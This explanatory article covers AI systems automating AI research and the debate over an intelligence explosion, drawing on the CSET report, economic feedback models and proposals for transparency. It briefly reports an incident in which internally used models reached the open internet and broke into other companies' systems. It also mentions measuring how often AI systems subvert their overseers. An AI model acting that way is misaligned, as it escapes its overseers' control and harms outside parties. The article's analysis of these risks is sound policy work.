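# AI that builds AI and the possibility of an intelligence explosion

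## What it means for AI to build AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most advanced systems now hand part of the work to those systems, which write code, run experiments and generate training data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this AI R&D automation. The term covers any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, from coding help to AI running the whole process.

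Better AI systems may do better AI research, which may in turn produce better AI systems. Some researchers expect this loop to end in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better successors at an increasing pace. The computer scientist I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. Others expect a limited speed-up, or expect people to stay central to the work however much of it machines take over.

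The more of the research AI systems do, the less of it people are likely to understand or be able to correct. Faster progress would also leave companies, governments and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. Toner and colleagues give both reasons for concern, as do Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

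### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Its abilities come from a training procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs, not from code that programmers write by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a model into stages that overlap in practice.

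Developers first collect data, mostly from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain the model. For a language model, this means having it predict text piece by piece and slightly correcting its weights after errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a good assistant.

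Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may train it further on worked examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward is based on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can train at length without a person marking its work. Developers alternate this training with evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to tools and other software and release it, or use it inside the company.

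Most of the research happens before the large training run begins. A researcher who thinks a new training method will help can test it with little compute by training two small models, one with the method and one without, and comparing them. If the method helps, the researcher tries it on larger models, because many ideas that work at one size work less well at another. Only methods that pass these tests go into the final run, where a mistake could waste months of work on many chips.

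This searching costs more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs behind released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates have wide margins. Because they measure spending, they probably overstate the share of actual calculation that goes to experiments, since chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run. They are also becoming outdated, as Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for all computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

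Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six kinds: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The work includes choosing a research direction, but much of it is finding out why a program crashed or watching a training run for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into two kinds, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

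### The inputs to progress

Three inputs to AI development matter most in the dispute over an intelligence explosion: researchers' labour, which supplies the ideas, code and judgement; experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas; and training compute, the computing power used to train the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds data and inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Inference compute becomes more important when AI does research, because every automated researcher needs chips to run on.

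A developer can improve a model with more computation or better software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, defines software as nearly everything except the hardware: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the selection of data, and the tools and instructions used with the finished model.

Effective compute puts the two routes on one scale by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose a company trains its next model with 4 times as much computation as its last, using new methods that get 3 times as much from each operation. Effective compute rises 4 × 3 = 12 times, so the new model should be roughly as capable as one trained with the old methods and 12 times the last model's computation. The improvement in methods is a compute multiplier of 3, because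 it gives the same capability with a third of the computation.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly methods improve, all of about a three- or fourfold gain in efficiency each year. Cunningham and colleagues find that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It follows the models that reached each capability level with the least training computation so far, and it includes gains from post-training. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, so a claim about "algorithmic progress" is hard to use without knowing what was measured.

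Another weakness of effective compute is that an algorithm's compute multiplier can depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm that is worth a factor of 2 in a tiny training run and a factor of 1,000 in a very large one. Someone who tested it only on small models would badly underrate it. Other improvements are hard to express as a multiplier at all. Forethought's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, for conversation and giving it a convenient interface. Effective compute is still the best common unit available, but it measures gains in efficiency much better than new abilities.

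If the number of chips stays fixed, effective compute can rise only through better methods. An intelligence explosion driven by improvements in algorithms, data and training methods alone would be a software intelligence explosion. Much of the recent argument concerns this version because it could move fastest. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

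### Assistance, full automation, recursion and explosion

AI helping with research, full automation of research, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are four different things, though people often treat them as one. An imaginary laboratory shows how some of them can occur without the others.

An AI laboratory might have a model that writes all the code and runs all the experiments, while twelve researchers decide what to test and whether to believe the results. The model may make the laboratory much faster, but the research would stop without the researchers. Full automation is the later stage at which AI systems drive the entire AI R&D process without needing human researchers.

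Suppose a laboratory's AI model plans, trains and tests a successor with no human help. The successor is cheaper to run and more pleasant to talk to, but no better at research, so the laboratory leaves the old model in charge of the next project. This is full automation without recursive self-improvement, because the successor's improvements don't help build the next model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, likewise notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a better component does not necessarily make a better researcher.

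Recursive self-improvement begins when each generation of AI helps to make the next. Suppose an AI's successor takes over the research and works 1.5 times as fast as the original. If good ideas are getting scarcer, the next two generations might reach only 1.75 and then 1.875 times the original speed, with each gain half the size of the last. Even if this process continued forever, the laboratory would never double its original speed. An explosion would require gains that feed back strongly enough to make each round of progress faster than the one before, and this acceleration would have to last long enough to matter.

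A company does not have to take these four steps in order. Recursive self-improvement can start while people still do most of the work, since a model that helps its makers build a more helpful model is already part of a loop. The "self" also does not require one program to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the possible passage from human-level to far more capable AI, uses the word only to describe the loop's structure.

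People use "recursive self-improvement" in senses different enough to cause confusion. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from a process in which people do almost all the work to one in which they do none, and includes cases where the gains die out. So the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun could be true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's. Ord's broader sense is more useful here because it leaves open how fast the process goes and who does the work, which are the points in dispute.

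Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between being able to automate research and actually automating it. AI might be able to match human researchers at equal cost while companies keep employing people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

### What a phase change would be

A phase change occurs when progress shifts from a steady rate to one that keeps rising because of its own results. A one-time increase in speed doesn't qualify. Suppose the efficiency of AI methods doubles every six months, roughly what Forethought estimated in 2025. The table shows how many months it would take to reach various total gains if that pace continues, if AI assistance permanently doubles it, and if each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

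| Total efficiency gain | Steady pace | Speed doubles once | Speed keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 times | 12 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 16 times | 24 | 12 | 16.4 |
| 64 times | 36 | 18 | 19.7 |
| 256 times | 48 | 24 | 21.6 |
| 1,024 times | 60 | 30 | 22.6 |

For the first 20 months, the laboratory whose speed doubled once is ahead. It gains a great deal, but after that first jump its pace stays constant, with methods doubling every three months throughout. In the laboratory whose speed keeps rising, the early months look ordinary, but the last fourfold gain takes about one month. An observer who compared the two only at the end of the first year could easily misjudge which one to worry about.

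Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up without any further outside input. The condition depends on the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the efficiency of AI methods rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. Economists call this percentage an elasticity. If it is above 1, growth in efficiency speeds up. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If it is below 1, growth slows.

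Some feedback may not be enough to speed up percentage growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling A multiplies the flow of improvements by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.4. But A is now twice as large, so percentage growth falls to about 70% of its former rate. With an elasticity of 1.4, the flow rises to about 2.6 times its former level, percentage growth rises to about 1.3 times its former rate, and the next doubling takes about three-quarters as long (last column of the table).

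If the pattern in that column continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues do define an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time, but they are describing a model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit would intervene first, and Ord stresses the time it takes to develop and train each new system. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still outrun any exponential curve, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use a looser definition, years of advances compressed into months or less, which avoids this problem and is better for judging real events.

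By that definition, a software-driven explosion requires a phase change, but a phase change might not be enough to produce one. The elasticity can drop as the work becomes limited by chips, data or tasks that only people can do. Acceleration might then fade after two or three doublings, leaving the laboratory working faster than before but no longer speeding up.

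## How the CSET report frames the question

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed-door workshop, lasting a day and a half, with people who disagreed about whether AI research would ever start to accelerate itself. The participants were AI researchers, policy specialists and forecasters from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI*, published by Toner and colleagues in January 2026, describes what the participants agreed on and tries to explain why they disagreed about the rest.

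The organisers had invited people with opposing views. Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity. In *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in February 2026, Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, recalled the two of them arguing with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic through the first coffee break. Carlini kept asking the others to name the earliest event on which their predictions would differ, and they had trouble finding one.

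Toner and colleagues drew five conclusions from the workshop:

1. Increasingly automated AI R&D could cause a major strategic surprise, and this justifies preparing now.
2. Frontier companies already use AI to speed up AI R&D, and they use it more as their models improve, often before releasing those models to the public.
3. Experts disagree about how fast automation will go and how much it will matter, and new data may not resolve the disagreement.
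4. Better indicators of automation would be valuable all the same.
5. Well-designed transparency measures could provide them. At present, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

The participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion is, but they broadly agreed that one is possible. Their agreement shows that informed people in both camps take the possibility seriously. It can't replace a survey of the field, because CSET chose the participants and Toner and colleagues give no vote counts.

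The workshop evidence that companies already use AI heavily in their research was mostly anecdotal. A machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. These are favourable cases, described by people who were unusually likely to benefit because they knew the models' weaknesses and could have the tools adapted to their own work. Sceptics could accept these accounts and still disagree about what they meant. Some observers see such tools as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others compare them to spreadsheets or modern programming languages.

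### Four models of automation

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold, and the report describes four of them.

In the productivity-multiplier model, AI does a growing fraction of AI R&D, and research becomes more productive as the fraction grows. Early systems do little of the work and add perhaps 20% to what people would achieve alone. The extra research produces better systems that can handle longer and harder tasks, and the boost grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are too hard to automate at first, but faster research soon produces systems that can do those too. Human involvement in the research falls towards zero, and so does human understanding of it. If the whole boost turned into speed, a year's research would take ten months at the start, about five weeks at 10 times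 and less than nine hours at 1,000 times.

The same process can fizzle. AI again takes over more and more of AI R&D, but each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next, so capability levels off fairly early. Compute might be too scarce, for example, or good ideas too hard to find. Whether the process fizzles or explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which the elasticity in the previous section measures.

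The Amdahl's law model is named after a rule in computer science that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less as the remaining parts limit the whole. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people still have to invent new research programmes or operate the data centres. Research could then go no faster than people can do those jobs. In this model, full automation never arrives, progress stays at a manageable pace, and people remain closely involved.

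In the expanding pie model, the list of research tasks keeps growing. Each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers discover that further progress needs new kinds of contributions that AI cannot yet make. Toner compares this to programming, where people no longer use punch cards or write most software in low-level machine instructions, but have found plenty of other work to do. Under this model, AI R&D may progress very rapidly, but people stay central to it.

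| Model | What AI takes over | Pace of progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier (explosion) | Everything | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards nothing |
| Productivity multiplier (fizzle) | A growing share of the work | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks as automation spreads |
| Amdahl's law | Certain kinds of task only | Manageable | Closely involved in the tasks that set the pace |
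| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while new ones appear | Possibly very rapid | Central, with changing duties |

A laboratory where AI has taken over the coding and doubled the speed of research would be consistent with every row of this table. On the podcast, Toner reduced the later differences to whether AI will ever replace everything human researchers do and, if it does, how soon other bottlenecks will limit progress. Someone who thinks research will always need people will favour Amdahl's law or the expanding pie, while someone who expects complete replacement still has to choose between an explosion and a fizzle.

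The models can also apply one after another. A laboratory's progress might be limited for years by a few tasks that AI cannot yet do, as in the Amdahl's law model, and then accelerate when AI learns to do the last of them. Modest gains from automation today are therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion later.

Toner has since described an outcome that the four models don't capture well. She pictures AI progress as an S-shaped curve, with a slow lead-up, a steep middle and a ceiling. She said on the podcast that people in this debate tend to expect either a short lead-up, a steep climb and a high ceiling, or a long lead-up, a gentle climb and a low ceiling. But a steep climb could meet a low ceiling, and a gentle one could go very high. By default, she expects something close to a plateau somewhere above human ability. The gains would stop compounding, as they do in a fizzle,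 but AI would already have surpassed people, which could be enough to transform the world.

### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. The other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in at least some important areas. The report claims that it will be hard to tell in advance from evidence which group is right, because each group's assumptions let it treat a contrary finding as temporary.

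Toner and colleagues give an example that can be interpreted either way. The leading models of 2025 had trouble operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard, something most office workers do without thinking. A sceptic could call this a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the screen, and predict quick improvement once the models had better tools.

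The other example is the rising share of research tasks that AI can do. People who expect fast progress think each newly automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. A sceptic can reply that AI is taking the easy tasks first, those that are simple to define and check, and that rapid progress on them would only bring researchers sooner to the tasks AI cannot do. Until a bottleneck slows research, it is hard to tell whether one exists.

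Some of the participants' own writing supports this. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls its main disagreement with Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan "paradigmatic". The team expects a self-improvement loop to produce models so capable that any present calculation of AI's limits will be irrelevant. Anyone who accepts this can admit every current weakness of AI without changing their forecast.

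The search for a near-term test continued after the workshop. In November 2025, Larsen, Kapoor, Carlini and three co-authors wrote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they had spent two days looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and had not found one. Both camps thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. So neither high benchmark scores nor failure to book flights reliably would be strong evidence against either camp.

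The two camps' explanations can still be tested, because they are themselves predictions. If a model struggles to use a mouse because of bad software, its performance should rise sharply when the software improves. If it doesn't, that explanation fails. A sceptic who says that AI has automated only the easy tasks is likewise predicting that progress will stall when those tasks run out. A series of contrary findings is harder for either camp to explain away than a single one.

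Both camps' long-range forecasts could fail outright. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The *Asterisk* article defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. In the other camp, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for such AI, and their team expected the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. They would struggle to explain it if no loop had begun by the mid-2030s. The evidence has already led them to push back their medians, which were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025.

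Such tests come too late to be much use as a warning. Two earlier ones look more promising. The first is to measure, before any explosion, how long real automation takes to follow once a model masters a benchmark. Both camps agree that a high benchmark score overstates how useful a model is in real work, but they disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could beat people at the software repairs in the SWE-bench benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence that automation is near. The lag would count against Narayanan and Kapoor if it lasted a few months and against their opponents if it lasted many years.

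The other early test is to watch what human researchers do with the time that AI frees. The expanding pie model would gain support if new kinds of necessary work kept appearing through several generations of models, and lose support if the human share of the work kept shrinking and nothing replaced it. Neither result would show how strongly fully automated research feeds back on itself. Someone would have to automate the research to learn that, and see whether each generation of AI arrived faster than the last. The report's pessimism on this last point seems justified.

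### What to measure

The participants wanted more data, despite their doubts about how to interpret it. Toner and colleagues arrange AI R&D tasks on a ladder with four rungs. Tasks on higher rungs require more sophistication, more experience, longer stretches of work and a wider view of the project, and they appear harder to automate.

1. Software and hardware engineering: writing and debugging code, making it run faster, managing clusters of chips and designing new ones.
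2. Conducting experiments: implementing them, gathering the data and analysing the results.
3. Ideation: proposing experiments and recognising what to learn from them.
4. Strategy and leadership: setting a direction, deciding priorities and coordinating the work.

The lower two rungs correspond roughly to a research engineer's job, and the upper two to a research scientist's. The division isn't exact, since designing a large software system may take more skill than running a simple experiment.

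When the report appeared, several benchmarks covered engineering and a few covered experiments. One of these, CORE-Bench, has 270 tasks based on reproducing the results of 90 scientific papers. Toner and colleagues knew of none for ideation or for strategy and leadership. They suggest testing ideation by having an AI look for ways to improve another model, and testing strategy by having it run a whole research campaign. A realistic test of this kind would need a laboratory's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs secret, and a model may already have been trained on the public equivalents.

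Full automation requires AI to do the work on the top rung, but there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation arrives, so there may be little warning. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues propose measuring how long AI takes to move between rungs. The times from the first to the second and from the second to the third might suggest when it would reach the fourth. That inference assumes the rungs differ mainly in degree. A sceptic who thinks strategy is a different kind of task from coding would reject it, so the remedy partly presupposes an answer to the question it is meant to help with.

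The report groups its proposed indicators into three classes and marks those that seem especially valuable or especially easy to collect now.

| Class | Indicator | Especially valuable | Easy to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| Broad abilities | Completing "messy" tasks | Yes | |
| Broad abilities | Absorbing new facts, skills and ideas on the job | Yes | |
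| AI R&D benchmarks | Software and hardware engineering | | Yes |
| AI R&D benchmarks | Conducting experiments | | Yes |
| AI R&D benchmarks | Ideation | | |
| AI R&D benchmarks | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Signs inside companies | How the company divides its R&D spending | | |
| Signs inside companies | Whom it hires and lays off | | |
| Signs inside companies | Size and sophistication of tasks it gives to AI | Yes | |
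| Signs inside companies | Which tasks AI R&D involves | | |
| Signs inside companies | Gap between internal and public models | | Yes |
| Signs inside companies | Measured pace of AI R&D progress | Yes | Yes |
| Signs inside companies | Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Yes |

A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of background knowledge, involves other people or changing conditions, or has no clear measure of success. Much real research is messy, but few benchmarks are, because clean tasks are much easier to write and mark. The models of the time were also weak at absorbing new knowledge on the job. They could use what they had seen in training or what someone supplied for the task, but unlike a new employee, they did not build up skill from week to week.

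Abilities and benchmarks can give early notice, since a model must be able to do a job before a company can hand the job over. They may also mislead, because test conditions differ from real ones. Changes inside companies are more direct evidence, but they tend to show up late. If automation came quickly, for example, a company's researchers could have little to do well before it laid anyone off or changed its hiring. A company's use of chips might be more informative. If it devotes a growing share of its experiment compute to experiments that AI designed, its managers have presumably come to trust the AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running.

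The marks are a first attempt, drawn from a longer list that participants generated and ranked. Oddly, "Which tasks AI R&D involves" has no mark in either column, although Toner and colleagues observe that a steady supply of new human tasks would suggest a lasting place for human researchers. This item is the most direct test of the expanding pie model on the list. Interviews with researchers, which the report does consider easy, might supply much of the information.

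*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that CSET's list leaves out, including how researchers divide their time, how much R&D spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. It also proposes tracking whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether human oversight keeps pace. CSET's indicators mostly cover how far and how fast automation has gone. The additions also cover whether people remain in control of it, which is much of the reason for tracking automation.

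### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Even complete automation of AI R&D would change little outside the AI companies if the resulting systems were good only at AI R&D. Workshop participants also disagreed about whether the systems would be this limited. Some found it self-evident that an AI that could do AI research could also do much else. Toner explained their reasoning on the podcast: such an AI could train a model for whatever task it liked, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others thought it would still struggle to design new biological molecules or to judge how foreign governments would react to a strategy, because those skills depend on contact with the world.

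Much depends on sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A system that needs only a handful of examples can move into a new field almost at once, without waiting for someone to collect many thousands. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research but much less about how other industries work, a shortage that Toner and colleagues call the "last-mile" data problem. They note that OpenAI has sent engineers to work with farmers in Iowa as part of a collaboration with the tractor maker John Deere. Even a company that had automated all of its own research could still need years of such visits to gather data from other industries.

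Trial and error is another obstacle. In many fields even the best experts can't reason their way to an answer. They have to run an experiment, look at the result and design the next one, so faster thinking shortens only part of the process. Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment at the company Noetik, gave the example of drug toxicity on the same podcast. Toxic effects can appear within seconds or after years, can depend on the dose and the species, and may harm the heart or thinking. Mahajan sees no real way to find out except to give the drug to a living animal and wait. Biology already has tens of thousands of doctoral students with good ideas, and most of those ideas go untested because testing costs too much.

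There are ways around some of this. Developers already train many robots in simulation, and materials scientists have begun to use laboratories that run experiments automatically. Clever software can sometimes replace better equipment, but Toner doubts that it always will, and said that a ship built in the 1960s is still a ship built in the 1960s. She leans towards scepticism about transfer, particularly for work that depends on persuading people or getting them to adopt something new.

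If the sceptics are right, governments will have some time to respond between the automation of AI research and its largest effects elsewhere. That time would probably be shortest in computer security, where an AI can often test its ideas entirely in software. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, point to the marked jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. In the scenarios that worry them most, jumps at least that large could come weekly or daily.

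This part of the dispute may be easier to study in advance than the explosion itself. Toner and colleagues propose three things that can be measured before AI R&D is fully automated: whether models learn new tasks from less data as automation increases, how well training in simulation carries over to real tasks, and whether attempts to automate data collection succeed.

### Strategic surprise and transparency

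Toner and colleagues use "strategic surprise" to describe a scenario in which a company automates most of its research and progress accelerates enormously. The company uses the new models internally instead of releasing them, perhaps because a better research tool is worth more as a secret than as a product. Outsiders see few signs until the systems begin operating in the wider world, when their effects are suddenly very large. A delay before those effects arrive would help governments only if they knew the acceleration had begun.

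In *Asterisk*, writers from both camps agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, whatever they think of its likelihood. In February 2026, Toner's impression was that the gap between internal and public models was not huge, though she had no inside information. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that she told *TIME* that the attempt by the world's wealthiest companies to fully automate AI R&D deserves a "what the fuck" reaction.

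Toner and colleagues give three reasons why companies' voluntary disclosures are patchy. Measuring automation takes effort, and companies have little incentive to make it. The results may reveal commercial secrets. Companies may also publish selectively to support a story that attracts investors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law for frontier AI, known as SB 53, did little to improve disclosure because neither focuses on indicators of automated research.

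The workshop did not settle on firm recommendations. The report offers several options:

- Companies could disclose key indicators, either voluntarily or under a legal requirement. They might give sensitive details to the government in confidence and publish a more general account.
- Lawmakers could protect employees who report dangerous activity even when it is legal. Most existing protections for whistleblowers cover only illegal conduct.
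- Regulators could cover models that companies use internally as well as those they release. The EU's AI Act may not reach internal use that takes place outside the EU.
- Governments could gather intelligence on automated research at foreign companies, and could prepare for faster progress in general by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and planning for disruption to jobs.

Participants with government experience said that frontier companies were often willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty to disclose could lead companies to leave those conversations to their lawyers, and it could keep requiring old measurements after researchers had found better ones. Toner and colleagues therefore also suggest informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships.

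Toner has since put more emphasis on outside checks. On the podcast she credited OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google, for publishing a good deal, but disliked how much of that was left to the companies to decide. She wanted them to update their risk measurements continuously, because internal use of a model can be dangerous before the product launches. She also favoured independent audits, which she said industry lobbying had repeatedly removed from proposed laws. She would most like the people directing AI research to keep understanding it, even if they direct millions of agents, rather than start something and lose track of what it is doing.

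Saif Khan, another co-author of the CSET report, helped turn its list of indicators into more detailed proposals in August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want companies to publish most of the indicators but advise against forcing them to. They would limit legal mandates to information about how companies manage risk, reports of serious incidents, documents that describe how a model should behave, and protection for whistleblowers. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Existing state laws are weaker. Khan and his colleagues say neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident that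 month in which models in internal use reached the open internet and broke into other companies' systems.

The CSET report also proposes a way to act without first settling who is right about an explosion. Governments and companies would agree in advance on thresholds at which automated research becomes too dangerous. If research crossed one, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety work, defences against misuse and wider use of existing AI. People who think an explosion is impossible could readily accept the plan, since they would expect it never to take effect. But someone has to detect when research has crossed a threshold, and under a voluntary system that depends on what companies disclose.

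In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI had accelerated the company's progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Commercial secrecy and the interest of investors, two of the CSET report's three reasons for distrusting voluntary disclosure, were both present. The secrecy may have been justified, but it left outsiders unable to check the estimate against its best evidence. Confidential disclosure to a government agency would at least have let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator check it.

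## The case that automated research would set off an explosion

The argument begins with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself. Its successor could do the same, and people would be left far behind.

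Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Most quotations stop there, but the sentence continues, as Gizmodo noted, with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

He expected its designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and offered a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories. AI developers have since made progress by training large networks, without much of that understanding. This doesn't affect the core of the argument, which doesn't depend on how people build the first machine.

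The argument leaves open the possibility that each generation of designers improves on the last by a smaller amount, as in the imaginary laboratory that never doubled its original speed. The philosopher David Chalmers named the premise needed to rule this out the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

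Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this gap into a question about investment. An AI, or a company using one, puts mental work into making AI faster, larger or better designed, and the improved AI can then do more mental work. The question is whether the return is large enough to keep the process growing when all of it is reinvested in further improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes,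 and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

The reaction grew so slowly because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If it had not needed the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much it returns, and cycle length matters a great deal for AI too.

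Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence. An AI or its owner might try to get round an obstacle, for one thing, while uranium doesn't. His evidence for high returns came partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' mental abilities seem to have kept improving without each step taking ten times as long as the last, although Yudkowsky called his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". His more persuasive argument is that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in many things, but never in faster neurons or larger brains. AI could reinvest its gains in its own equivalent of these, so past economic growth may be a poor guide to what would happen.

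### The argument from a larger workforce

The modern version of the argument replaces Good's single brilliant machine with a very large number of automated researchers. In a prominent statement of it in September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it, though they stressed how uncertain it remains. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of computing's Turing Award, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

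The list of names shows that the idea has serious support, including at two of the companies trying to automate their research, but it is weaker evidence that the calculations are right. Tom Davidson of Forethought helped write this paper, the two Forethought reports used below and the main economic model of the subject, so the agreement among these sources is less independent than it looks.

The argument has four premises:

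1. AI can come to do all of AI research.
2. A company could run enough copies of that AI to form a workforce far larger than today's.
3. Better software would make this workforce larger and more able.
4. Each gain in software would outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next.

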